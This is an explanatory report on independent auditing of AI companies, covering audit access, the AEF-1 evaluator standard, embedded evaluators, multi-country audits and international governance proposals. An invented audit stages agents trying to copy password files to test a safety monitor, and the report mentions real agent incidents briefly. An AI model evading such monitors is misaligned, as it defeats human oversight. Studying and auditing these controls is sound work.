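Charnock and colleagues think auditors should have access to the same information as employees who do similar risk assessments, and that a company should refuse a request only for a specific reason, which it shares with the auditor. To protect secrets, the company can issue monitored laptops, keep certain files on its premises, or divide the most sensitive material among different auditors. If it refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

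The company then gives the auditors a list of twelve agent systems. They compare it with the computing records and find two more, which a research team built and never connected to the monitoring software, so the company has not kept its first promise. In interviews, researchers explain that connecting a system takes a week and that their manager let them skip it.

For the second promise, the auditors draw 60 serious alerts at random from the past six months and find that staff reviewed all of them within 24 hours. If 5% of all reviews had been late, the chance of finding no late reviews in the sample would be 0.95 to the sixtieth power, or about 4.6%. The auditors can be fairly confident that the true rate of late reviews is below their 5% limit, as long as nobody has removed alerts from the log.

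Records cannot show whether the monitor detects bad behaviour, so the auditors also test the monitor itself. They stage 40 incidents, some involving an agent that tries to copy a file of passwords, and the monitor catches 31. In the company's own test, it had caught 38 out of 40. The auditors repeat that test, get the same score, and see that its incidents were much easier to detect. The company had reported its score honestly, but the test was too weak to justify managers' confidence in it. Auditors who had to use the company's test would have missed this.

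The company now reads a draft and can correct mistakes, for instance by showing that one of the two unmonitored systems had been switched off in the spring. The auditors record any objection they reject, so that readers can judge it. The company may also ask for redactions. Under the terms that Charnock and colleagues propose, it could remove a description of the tricks that fooled the monitor, because an attacker could copy them, but it could not remove the score of 31 out of 40 just because the score is embarrassing. The auditors keep editorial control and tell readers whether any redaction affects the conclusions. An arbitrator can settle any remaining disputes.

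The final report states the audit's scope, any exclusions, the assurance level, and the conclusions with their reasoning, and it recommends changes. Supporters differ on who should publish it. Brundage and colleagues would send the full report to the board, senior executives and sometimes regulators, while the company could publish a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. Charnock and colleagues want the evaluators themselves to publish detailed reports at least every quarter. When evaluators publish, outsiders have more to check and the company has less control over what is emphasized.

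After the audit, a senior employee has to answer for the company's response, and the company publishes a list of the recommendations it will adopt, with a plan for each. Serious problems that it leaves unresolved go to the board or a similar oversight body. Each audit conclusion should state the conditions it depends on, such as the version of the monitoring software, and expire when they change. Auditors might review management once or twice a year, but they need automated checks for settings that engineers can change in an afternoon.

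### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have begun to standardise the terms on which they work with developers. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) counts twelve member organisations. The Forum released its first standard, AEF-1, on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The standard, titled *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, includes a checklist.

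AEF-1 sets conditions for the evaluator's work but does not define a safe result. SecureBio, a Forum member that tests models for biological risks and helped write the standard, explains how it meets each part. For access and resources, it tests a version of the model as close as possible to the one customers will get, and also asks for a version without safety filters or safety training. If its access was too limited to support a judgement, it says so in its public report.

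SecureBio has freedom of analysis because it chooses its own methods and controls the interpretation and writing. Developers see the report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings. For transparency, SecureBio lists the tests it ran, the tools and settings it used, and which model versions it could access and for how long. It may withhold details that would help someone make a weapon, but must then say whether the omission affects its conclusions.

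The standard also allows an evaluator to accept payment for its costs, but not payment that depends on the findings. One clause requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes this clause and criticises it as too weak.

AEF-1's early users included SecureBio, METR and Transluce. An evaluator can meet the standard while testing a single model from outside, so meeting it doesn't amount to an audit of the company.

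### The letter on embedded evaluators

In September 2026 several company leaders endorsed embedding evaluators inside their companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that his company was "unilaterally committing" to it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised employee-like access as well. Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support without making the same commitment. The AI Evaluator Forum responded on 18 September with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter also links to a post by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as one of the calls for embedding evaluators. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

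The letter calls on all frontier companies to embed evaluators and sets five minimum conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent and have full editorial control. AI companies do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings.
2. Each company admits several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and lets them say publicly where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
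3. Evaluators can be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak directly to the company's board and publish their evidence, after a time-limited redaction process that protects only matters such as trade secrets, privacy and public safety.
4. The company does not retaliate for unflattering results. Evaluators have protection against lawsuits brought to punish them, and funding that continues even if the company is unhappy.
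5. Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff, with exceptions for the data of customers and other third parties.

Several of these conditions go beyond what SecureBio describes under AEF-1. An evaluator who tests a model from outside has little need to go to the company's board, but an auditor who works inside the company for months, and whose next project depends on the same managers, has more to lose by annoying them.

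Companies can also use the word "embedded" loosely. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research and METR, and presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

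### Why supporters do not want to rely on governments alone

A government institute could do the same work without the risk of losing a client, but Brundage and colleagues want private organisations to carry out most audits under public supervision. They argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to adapt as quickly as companies change their models. Their argument is less convincing for Britain and the United States, whose institutes have found problems before release that developers then fixed. But auditing a whole company takes much more labour than testing one model, and the institutes would have to repeat the audit for every developer, year after year.

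The argument about power applies even where a government has plenty of experts. Governments already regulate AI and use it for national security. If they also did all the auditing, the public would depend on one institution to judge whether a system was safe, including a system that its own army wanted to use. Private auditors have different incentives and are likely to make different mistakes. But the field is small for now, and a dozen organisations with similar views could all miss the same problems.

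Auditors who work with several companies can also recognise a weakness they have seen elsewhere and pass on ways to fix it. Their reports could help people who have no part in regulation. A hospital choosing an AI system, or an insurer setting the hospital's premium, could rely on an existing audit of the developer instead of investigating for itself.

Brundage and colleagues still want governments to set minimum requirements for auditors' skill and independence, supervise the auditors, and punish negligent work. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, set up in response to accounting scandals such as Enron to inspect the auditors of companies listed on US stock markets. A similar body for AI could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation. Governments could also refuse to buy AI systems for health or defence from developers without a suitable audit.

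### Limits that supporters acknowledge

The AI Evaluator Forum says in its letter that embedded evaluators cannot meet every need for oversight, and should supplement public transparency and wider access for researchers. Embedding can also cause problems for companies, because evaluators may come across trade secrets by accident and they take up staff time that could go to other safety work. Charnock and colleagues think that vetting, supervision and standard contracts can make these problems manageable. They also point out that the two pilots were too brief and narrow to cover everything that matters.

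Many companies will not volunteer for audits. If only careful developers pay for them, those developers bear an extra cost while the most dangerous practices stay hidden. Brundage and colleagues doubt that market pressure will be enough to change this, particularly for developers with few business customers to reassure. They say that their proposals suit developed, largely Western countries and do not address the political and cultural obstacles to auditing companies in China. The proposals also do not fit developers that publish their models' weights, since anyone can then run a copy without the developer's safeguards.

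Weak promises and standards also make an audit easy to pass. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could overlook the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. The organisation does not oppose independent audits, and its chief technologist signed the Forum's letter.

Finally, auditors can report a problem but cannot make a company fix it. Apollo Research concedes that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings do not influence decisions about developing new models. The invented company could accept every finding about its monitoring and still leave the research team's agent unconnected, and the auditors could only tell the board and the public.

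## The case for public-interest audits shared between countries

Auditors who work inside an AI company can learn a great deal, but developers, about a dozen evaluation groups and a few governments currently decide what the auditors look for. Most of these decision-makers are in rich countries. Some researchers and organisations think this is a serious flaw, and believe an audit serves the public only if people outside the company, and outside a handful of wealthy states, can choose what to examine, run the tests and publish the results.

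Supporters want public-interest audits, whose commissioner, funding, scope and publication rules serve the public rather than the audited company. Hiring an independent auditor isn't enough, because an honest auditor can still leave out the question that matters most to the people affected. Dias gives an example from India in *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a 2026 brief for the non-profit Partnership on AI. The BBQ benchmark, a common bias test, covers nine kinds of bias, including race, religion and disability, but not caste. A developer could pass it honestly and still release a model that treats lower-caste job applicants worse. Indian evaluators had to check and rewrite the questions, translate them into seven languages and devise new ways to score the answers before they could start testing.

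The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific organisation based in Switzerland, asked 16 experts to work out what makes an audit trustworthy. They deliberated for nine months. IPIE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) announced their framework, which says auditors should be independent and highly qualified, have full access to models and data, consider effects in different cultures and environments, and publish their findings. IPIE's *Towards A Global AI Auditing Framework* (2025) reports that current audits rarely involve independent auditors or account for global effects.

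The IPIE experts want audits to be broader and more open than Brundage and colleagues do. Their audits would cover the whole supply chain, from mining rare earths in Africa to developing models in Asia, and the people affected would have a say in what happens afterwards. Audits this broad need many more specialists than a check of one company's safeguards, and most countries have few of them.

### Unequal capacity

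Dias interviewed 20 practitioners in Asia, Latin America and Africa, many of whom described a shortage of computing power as a major obstacle. About 75% of the world's clusters of GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, are in the United States, and only 33 countries have data centres that can train or run AI. Budgets also differ widely. In 2025 the US safety institute received roughly $82 million, the UK's $65 million, the EU's $51 million and Canada's $36.5 million. India initially set aside about $2 million for similar work, and Brazil about $7 million. Trained people are scarce too, and many leave for better-paid jobs abroad.

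A single round of tests need not be expensive for a government. Stanford University's HELM, a broad 2022 evaluation of 30 language models, required $38,001 in fees for the closed models and about 19,500 GPU hours for the open ones. The fees come to about 2% of India's initial allocation. But developers release new models every few months, so a country that wants to keep checking them needs permanent staff and computers.

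Smaller countries may also be afraid to ask for evidence. The EU's AI Act, which obliges foreign developers to give regulators documents about their models, drew threats of tariffs. Dias thinks a poorer country with a similar law could face the same pressure and have more trouble resisting it, especially if it depended on foreign aid. Many of these countries have also had little say in the international rules. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 countries took part in none of seven important AI governance initiatives outside the UN, while seven countries took part in all of them.

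A study published in November 2026 suggests that giving poorer countries more money, computing time and places in joint projects would not be a sufficient remedy.

### Control over design and resources

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people who take part in an evaluation have any control over it. It looks at four dimensions: power, access, adequacy and independence. The researchers work at Oxford, the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg and the Centre for AI Security and Access.

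Power over a shared test has two parts. Design authority means deciding which harms to test for, which tasks to use and how to score them. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computers, data, funding and model access that the test depends on. In the hypothetical fraud test described earlier, a country that wrote half the scenarios would have some design authority, but it would have no infrastructure authority if only the other country could run the agent and could refuse to run it again.

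Access covers the terms on which evaluators get these resources, such as how long they can use them and whether the provider can withdraw them. The researchers judged adequacy by asking whether the test was rigorous and whether it suited the place it was supposed to describe. Evaluators are independent if they can choose what to test, publish what they find and repeat the work on later models without a supplier's approval.

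The researchers searched for African evaluation projects that ran between November 2022 and December 2025. They assessed 47 of more than 200 sources in detail and kept 12 projects. Three of the researchers independently classified every project, then discussed their differences until they agreed.

| Project | Who designed it | Who controlled the resources | Independence of African participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
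| NAAIMES test of safeguards in ten languages | Outsiders | Outsiders | None |
| Kenya's part in the NAAIMES test of agents | Partly Kenya | Outsiders | Minimal |
| Georgia Tech study of medical models and herbal remedies | Outsiders | Outsiders | Not assessed |
| Barcelona study of fetal ultrasound scans | Outsiders | Outsiders | Not assessed |
| Uhura, a test in six African languages | Africans | Outsiders | Partial |
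| AfroBench, a test in 64 African languages | Africans | Outsiders | Partial |
| IrokoBench, a test in 17 African languages | Africans | Outsiders | Partial |
| Kenyan critique of OpenAI's HealthBench | Africans | None used | Critique only |
| Rwandan review of AI in universities | Africans | None used | Analysis only |
| Lelapa AI's language model | Africans | Partly Africans | Partial |
| Sunbird AI's speech recognition study | Africans | Africans | High |
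| SAfriSenti, a collection of labelled tweets | Africans | Africans | High |

The researchers call the first four projects extractive collaboration, because African participants supplied labour, data or limited ideas for other people's work. They call the next five dependent innovation and the last three constrained independence, since even the best-placed teams were short of money or relied on volunteers.

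Uhura shows that a team can control an evaluation's design and still depend on the companies whose models it tests. Masakhane, an African research community, translated two English benchmarks and published its results independently. But it could access OpenAI's and Anthropic's models only through online services that the companies could withdraw. OpenAI also provided free credits and employed several of the co-authors.

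Expensive hardware was not always the obstacle. The Barcelona researchers trained their model on one ordinary graphics card and tested it on scans of 120 patients from hospitals in five African countries. Ten co-authors from African institutions are credited with collecting images, but not with any part in the design or analysis. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, designed and ran its own study with about 20 hours of GPU time, which the Hewlett Foundation paid for.

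Design authority alone never brought more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They also treat a foundation's grant as under the evaluator's control, and a company's free credits as at most partly under it. This distinction is reasonable while the grant lasts, but Sunbird still needs a new grant to continue. The twelve projects were also well documented publicly, so they may not be typical of others.

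### Who did what in the joint tests

African evaluators might lack control simply because they have few resources. To check this, the researchers also studied NAAIMES, most of whose members are rich. They recorded what each of the ten members did in three joint exercises: a pilot in November 2024, tests of several languages and of hacking skills in February 2025, and tests of agents in July 2025. This gave 29 records rather than 30 because the United States skipped the last exercise. Seven of the 29 lack the member's role because the pilot's report lists only its three leaders.

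The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Singapore and Britain helped lead every exercise, and the United States and Japan each helped lead one. Australia ran its own tests in both later exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office did so in July 2025. Unusually, the AI Office had no recorded part in designing the tests it ran.

There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. Kenya's part in the design grew, however. In February its staff annotated answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis. By July they had built ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and France's was the only other institute outside the leadership to contribute new tasks. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and supplied the annotation guides. Canada, which has a much larger budget than Kenya, translated, annotated and analysed material in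 Cantonese and Farsi, so national income cannot be the only reason some institutes appear not to have run models.

Canada and Kenya may have preferred this role. The researchers relied on public documents, which don't show whether an institute asked to run models. The reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. Two of the three exercises are also among the twelve African projects because Kenya took part in them, so this part of the study does not independently confirm the first.

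Developers do not seem to have caused the division of labour. The pilot and the February language tests used models whose weights anyone can download, so no company could have refused Kenya access to them. The exercises were also trials of testing methods, not audits of companies, but they are still useful evidence because a shared audit could easily copy how NAAIMES members divided the work.

Adan and colleagues draw three conclusions, which they call governance propositions. First, more access can leave a country just as dependent if someone else still sets the priorities and runs the tests. Second, funding separate projects can produce good studies but not a lasting ability to check models as they change. (Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate of several years but, on the public record, no computers of its own for this work.) Third, deciding what counts as harm is a question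 of who governs as well as a technical one, so participants should design the tests together.

The researchers also propose conditions for future joint tests. Each participant would lead testing for at least one category of harm, including its scoring, and would get direct access to computing and models under written terms lasting several years. Tasks would reflect the risks in participants' own countries. Evaluators would check automated graders in every language, since those graders were least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in the July 2025 exercise. Participants could publish separately and keep using what they had helped build. According to the public record, Kenya's role in that exercise did not fully meet any of these conditions.

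### Five ways to organise a shared audit

Countries could share control of audits through several kinds of institution. Some already exist for AI, while others come from different fields.

| Arrangement | Who commissions | Who pays | Who does the work | Who publishes | Who can act on the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety institutes divide the work | The institutes together | Their governments | The institutes, so far mainly the leaders | The institutes together | Each government, if its laws allow |
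| Countries recognise each other's accredited auditors | The company, or a regulator that requires an audit | Usually the company | A private auditor | The company or the auditor, depending on the rules | Regulators in each country that accepts the audit |
| Several regulators accept one audit | The company | The company | An auditor that the regulators jointly recognise | Usually nobody, though regulators get the report | Each regulator, under its own law |
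| National audit offices work jointly | Each audit office | Taxpayers | The audit offices | The audit offices | Parliaments and the audited ministries |
| An international scheme certifies systems | A company that wants the label | Certified companies, through fees | An accredited certifier | The scheme | The scheme, by withdrawing the label, and customers |

Safety institutes do not depend on developers for their income. But NAAIMES has no power over developers, so its member institutes can share tests of models more easily than audits of companies. Rotating the leadership would be an easy way to spread control, provided that each new leader also received the computers needed to run the tests.

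Under mutual recognition, a Kenyan firm with the right accreditation could audit a Californian developer, and regulators in Brazil or France would accept its report. This requires countries to agree on what makes an auditor competent. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard from July 2025, sets competence rules for AI auditors. BSI, the British standards body, says that hundreds of British firms already offer AI assurance, and that many of them also develop AI, which raises doubts about their independence.

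Accreditation would not give auditors access or make anyone act on their findings. DRCF's *Algorithmic audit*, a paper by a group of British regulators, suggests that regulators may have to secure both. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) warns that audit rules are likely to overlap if each country writes its own. But Dias points out that strict common requirements could drive auditors in poorer countries out of business, because many came to the work by unusual routes and struggle to get credentials that foreigners recognise.

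### The Medical Device Single Audit Program

Medical device regulators have shared audits for years. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, a company that sells heart monitors in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States can satisfy all five countries' regulators with one audit instead of a separate inspection for each.

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Medical Device Single Audit Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) explains that the manufacturer chooses an auditing firm from a list and pays it. Auditors check the manufacturer's quality controls against an international standard and the rules of each country where it sells. They grade every fault from 1 to 5, write a standard report and share the results with the regulators. They return every year and repeat the full audit every third year.

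The regulators focus on supervising the auditors. They decide together which firms to recognise, and they assess each firm every year. They also send their own staff to watch some audits. These observers are not allowed to help the auditors, and they judge only the quality of the audit, not the manufacturer.

Each country keeps its own powers. Canada requires the audit for all but the lowest-risk devices. The FDA accepts it in place of routine inspections but still sends its own inspectors when it has a specific reason. If a manufacturer failed its last Brazilian inspection, Brazil ignores the report until the manufacturer passes a new one. The five countries therefore didn't have to agree on a single law, which is encouraging for AI governance. The programme covered 7,357 facilities in 2025 (Levy, Pilgrim and Loh, 2026, *MDSAP Updates and Possible Requirement in Brazil*), and Brazil now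 bases 65% of its manufacturing certificates for medical devices on these audits.

The programme is less impressive as a public-interest audit. Manufacturers choose and pay their auditors, and the regulators do not even publish a list of participating companies. Control is also unequal. FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)* lists Kenya and South Africa as affiliates. According to FDA's *MDSAP Roles and Responsibilities* (2024), affiliates take no part in decisions and cannot access the shared database, so they have to ask manufacturers for the reports.

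Kenya's medical regulator is therefore in much the same position as its AI institute, except that the regulator has a written route to full membership. It must spend at least three years as an affiliate and two as an observer, and then it needs confidentiality agreements with every full member, enough staff to chair the programme in English for two years, and at least two full-time employees to supervise auditors. The lower tier still attracts regulators. Malaysia's Medical Device Authority became an affiliate in September 2025 and accepts the reports in its own approvals. Britain and South Korea have shown interest in full membership, according to MedTech Europe's *Call to manufacturers* (2026).

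Shared audits of frontier AI models would start from a weaker position, because most countries have neither national laws to enforce for these models nor an agreed standard for quality management. The medical regulators had both before they combined their audits.

### Audit offices and international bodies

National audit offices check how governments spend public money and run public services. They report to parliaments and don't rely on fees from the bodies they audit. The offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom wrote *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms* together to fill a gap in guidance for public auditors, and it includes a catalogue that auditors can work through. Germany's audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof, describes it in *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* as the first internationally agreed white paper on such audits.

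The five offices first issued the guidance in 2020 and updated it in 2023, according to *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*, from Norway's Riksrevisjonen. The Dutch office also wrote its own framework and in 2022 applied it to nine algorithms the Dutch government used. So far the offices have shared a method more than an audit. The guidance covers algorithms in public administration, and the NAO's *How to audit artificial intelligence models* reported that British auditors were finding few examples of machine learning in government decisions at the time. An audit office can ask a ministry what it checked before buying a model, but usually has no right to enter the developer's offices. A government could require this access for its auditors in the purchase contract.

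International bodies offer broader representation but have less power. In August 2025, the United Nations set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI. Its mandate is to write an annual assessment of the evidence. This could identify risks that auditors neglect, but the panel does not audit companies.

The Forum on Information and Democracy's *A Voluntary Certification Mechanism for Public Interest AI* (2024) proposes a label for AI systems, modelled on Fairtrade. Civil society would lead the scheme, and half of its representation would come from the Global South. Companies and governments might have only a symbolic role. A company would assess itself and then apply to an accredited certifier.

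This kind of label lets people other than developers define what a good system is, but a developer that expects to fail can choose not to take part. The Forum on Information and Democracy notes that a similar scheme, run by the Forest Stewardship Council since the 1990s, covers only about 5% of the world's forests, although it has also influenced legislation.

### An audit by three countries

In a hypothetical audit with invented rules and numbers, Kenya, Brazil and Canada want to check a developer's claim that its assistant is equally reliable in every language at refusing to help with financial scams. The company reports a 95% refusal rate in English.

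A council with one representative from each country commissions the audit and decides that the assistant must refuse at least 85% of scam requests in each country's chosen language. If the representatives can't agree on a question within 30 days, two votes are enough to decide it. The company has no vote.

The company pays a fixed fee into a common fund as a condition of selling to any of the three governments. The council uses the fund to hire an accredited auditor and to give each national team its own computing budget for three years. The company pays much of the cost, as in the medical programme, but it can't choose the auditor or threaten to take its business elsewhere.

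Each country leads one part of the test. The Kenyan team writes 300 requests in Kiswahili about mobile-money scams, the Brazilian team writes in Portuguese about instant bank transfers, and the Canadian team writes in French about telephone banking. All three teams send their requests to the assistant themselves. Meanwhile, the auditor visits the company to confirm that the teams are testing the version customers use, and to see what happens to complaints about fraud. The auditor finds that the company has staff who can read complaints in English, French and Portuguese, but nobody who reads Kiswahili.

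The assistant passes in French and Portuguese. In Kiswahili, an automated grader counts 261 refusals out of 300, or 87%, which would also be a pass. But the Kenyan team insists on reading the answers and finds that 27 of those counted as refusals begin with a warning and then give usable instructions. (Reviewers found a similar problem in Kiswahili in the real joint test of February 2025.) The corrected rate is 234 out of 300, or 78% (95% confidence interval about 73% to 82%). If another country had controlled the scoring and trusted the grader, the audit would have reported a pass.

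Each team publishes its own chapter within 60 days, once the company has had a chance to correct mistakes and request redactions.

Only the governments can act, each under its own law. On its own, Kenya might hesitate to offend a large foreign company. The three governments therefore agreed before the audit that they would all suspend new contracts if the assistant failed in even one language. A year later, their national audit offices check whether the ministries kept that promise.

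Other arrangements would have missed part of this. Safety institutes working alone could have found the weak refusals but would have had no right to see how the company handled complaints. The developer might never have applied for a voluntary label.

### Speed and security

Critics can object that this kind of sharing is too slow. The medical programme's council decides by consensus, and only when every full member takes part. In 2012, regulators set up a group to design the programme, and they did not finish the pilot until the end of 2016. If an AI council took even one year to agree on its questions, it might audit a model that the developer had already replaced.

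Giving more countries control over audits can also be dangerous. Every extra team with access to an unreleased model is another target for thieves, and some governments might pass what they learn to their own hackers. Institutes with well-protected laboratories therefore have a good reason to withhold some material, especially their tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons.

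Supporters can answer that most of the delay comes from setting up the institution. Once it exists, one audit can replace several, and national teams can work at the same time. For the next model, the three countries in the example could keep their pass mark, scoring rules and publication dates, and replace only the scenarios.

Countries can also share control without each having a copy of the model. The Kenyan team only had to send requests and read the answers. Medical regulators exchange confidential information under written agreements, and AI auditors could do the same. For the most sensitive tests, a country could help choose the question and see the result without receiving the dangerous details.

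These answers work well for fraud, discrimination and poor performance in particular languages, problems that distant testers easily miss. They work less well for weapons tests or for inspecting a model's weights, where a small group of trusted institutes may be safer. But someone then has to decide which countries belong to the group, and strict security rules can exclude the same countries that lack control now. The medical programme's staffing and confidentiality conditions already make full membership difficult for a small regulator.

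Richer members could pay for the staff and secure facilities that poorer ones need. Dias recommends that wealthy governments lend experts and provide cloud computing, and that developing countries pool data and computing power among themselves. The UN is also launching a Global Fund for AI, which could pay for some of this if its managers prioritize auditing. Adan and colleagues would add that the funding must last several years and give recipient countries authority over what to test, or they will still depend on someone else to run the audit.

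## The case for binding international rules and the case for national, voluntary testing

The three governments in the invented audit agreed beforehand to suspend their contracts if the assistant failed. Real governments disagree about whether to bind themselves and the companies they host in this way. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of about twenty countries called for mandatory testing of frontier models and for work on an international institution that could help verify compliance. Eight days later, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord in Washington, and President Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing".

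The two sides disagree about whether testing should be compulsory and whether countries should run it together. A country can make testing compulsory without a treaty, and many American campaigners want their government to do so. Countries can also cooperate without compelling anyone, as NAAIMES members do. But people who doubt that companies will keep voluntary promises often doubt that governments will keep theirs, so demands for compulsory testing and international rules tend to appear together.

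### The September call

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* has three demands, in the version that the President of the Republic of Finland published:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
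3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The Finnish list has signatories from Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, as well as the president of the European Commission. Other leaders can still join. Stanciuc pointed out that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September. Britain, France and Japan did sign the Paris Call for AI safety and security in November.

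The call is a declaration, so it doesn't make anything mandatory by itself. Its first demand is directed at companies but doesn't specify which government would compel them, and its third is only that states "explore" an institution. But it goes further than most earlier declarations by describing what the institution might do. Few of the signatory countries have a frontier developer. Their influence comes mainly from their markets, since a developer that wants customers in Germany or Singapore has to follow that country's law.

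### Why voluntary promises may not hold

Supporters of binding rules think competition puts careful companies at a disadvantage. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask for an immediate treaty.

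In an invented example of this pressure, two developers each decide whether to spend three months testing a new model. If both test, each earns $8 billion. If only one tests, it earns $3 billion while its rival reaches customers first and earns $10 billion. If neither tests, accidents damage trust in the whole industry and each earns $5 billion. Whatever the other does, a developer earns more by skipping the tests ($10 billion instead of $8 billion, or $5 billion instead of $3 billion). So both skip them and earn $5 billion each, although each would have earned $8 billion if both had tested.

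A $4 billion fine for skipping the tests changes the outcome. A developer that skips them earns $6 billion if its rival tests and $1 billion if its rival also skips. Testing still earns $8 billion in the first case and $3 billion in the second, so both developers test. But if they are in different countries and only one country imposes the fine, the developer there tests and earns $3 billion, while its foreign rival skips the tests and earns $10 billion. The developer that tests will soon complain to its government that the law is ruining its business. This is the main reason to make rules international as well as binding.

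Real companies have other reasons to test, such as lawsuits and customers who ask for evidence, and these may be enough without a fine. The signatories of a letter to the US Senate dated 16 September 2026 disagree. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published the letter, which was signed by twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute, and five individuals, including the New York State Assembly member Alex Bores and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.

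They want the government, not AI companies, to set enforceable safety standards, and they want audits to be mandatory and independent. They argue that voluntary transparency measures reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They cite the summer's incidents with AI agents, the accounts of several whistleblowers, and companies that were not fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They also ask Congress to set a minimum that states can exceed, because they fear Congress will replace strong state laws with a weak federal one. They do not ask for an international body in the letter. An American law of this kind would still cover several of the world's leading developers, which no agreement among the September signatories could do directly.

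### Certifying countries instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and co-authors proposed an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions. It would check how well each state supervises AI and leave the supervision of companies to that state.

States would first agree on minimum standards for national oversight. The standards might require a regulator that licenses frontier developers, sees their test results and can stop a release. Each state would then write the standards into its own law and give a regulator the staff to apply them. Assessors from the international organisation would study the law and a sample of the regulator's decisions. If both met the standards, the organisation would certify the country, and it could withdraw the certificate if supervision became lax.

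If the developer of the fraud agent described earlier were in a certified country, the assessors would ask whether the regulator received the score, who compared it with the limit, and what happened next. They would not run the 50 scenarios again. If an official had filed the report without acting on it, the country could lose its certificate even if the agent never defrauded anyone.

Trade rules would enforce certification. Certified countries would ban imports of goods with AI in their supply chains from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell them the specialised hardware that AI needs. Both rules could be conditions of certification, so a country that kept trading freely with uncertified countries would lose its own certification. Trager and co-authors borrowed parts of this design from the bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and controls on money laundering.

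Governments would have to concede less under this design than under international inspections. A state can let foreigners read its regulator's files without letting them into its companies' laboratories, and the organisation doesn't need copies of secret tests or model weights. It also needs far fewer specialists than a body that tests every model.

The trade ban is less convincing. It would put pressure on a government only if the certified countries together were too big a market to lose. If the September signatories started without the United States, they would have to give up much American software or grant so many exceptions that the ban had little effect. Customs officials would also have to decide which goods embody AI. A chatbot subscription clearly does, but it is harder to say whether a car does if its engineers used a chatbot to write some of its software, as may soon be true of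 most cars.

### A consortium of evaluators

In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) proposed a consortium of AI developers and outside evaluators that would organise the testing itself. The paper listed only six publicly known third-party evaluators of large risks to society at the time, including Apollo Research and the RAND Corporation. Those that worked with the leading developers seemed to concentrate on extreme risks, such as help with weapons, and to neglect other widespread harms.

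The paper treats this mainly as a coordination problem. If six evaluators, six developers and ten regulators each had to make a separate arrangement with every organisation outside their own group, they would need 156 arrangements (36 between evaluators and developers, 60 between regulators and evaluators, and 60 between regulators and developers). With a consortium in the middle, each organisation needs only one, for a total of 22. These numbers are illustrative, but the advantage grows quickly as more countries set up institutes.

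The consortium would decide which evaluations to do first, accredit evaluators and delegate the work to them. A developer that chooses its own evaluator may prefer a lenient one, and evaluators who need the business may compete to be lenient. Having the consortium assign the evaluator could prevent these incentives. The paper also proposes that members coordinate their response when an evaluation finds a serious danger, so that a company that delays its model doesn't lose the market to a competitor.

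This is the least coercive of the three designs, and many supporters of voluntary testing could accept it. Its weakness is that developers, as members, would help govern the body that evaluates them. A developer that disliked a result could also leave, unless a government had made membership compulsory.

### An atomic energy agency for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes peaceful nuclear technology and sends inspectors to check that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, uses the IAEA as the model for an International AI Agency. The agency would promote research and share AI's benefits, while also developing safeguards and monitoring whether states comply.

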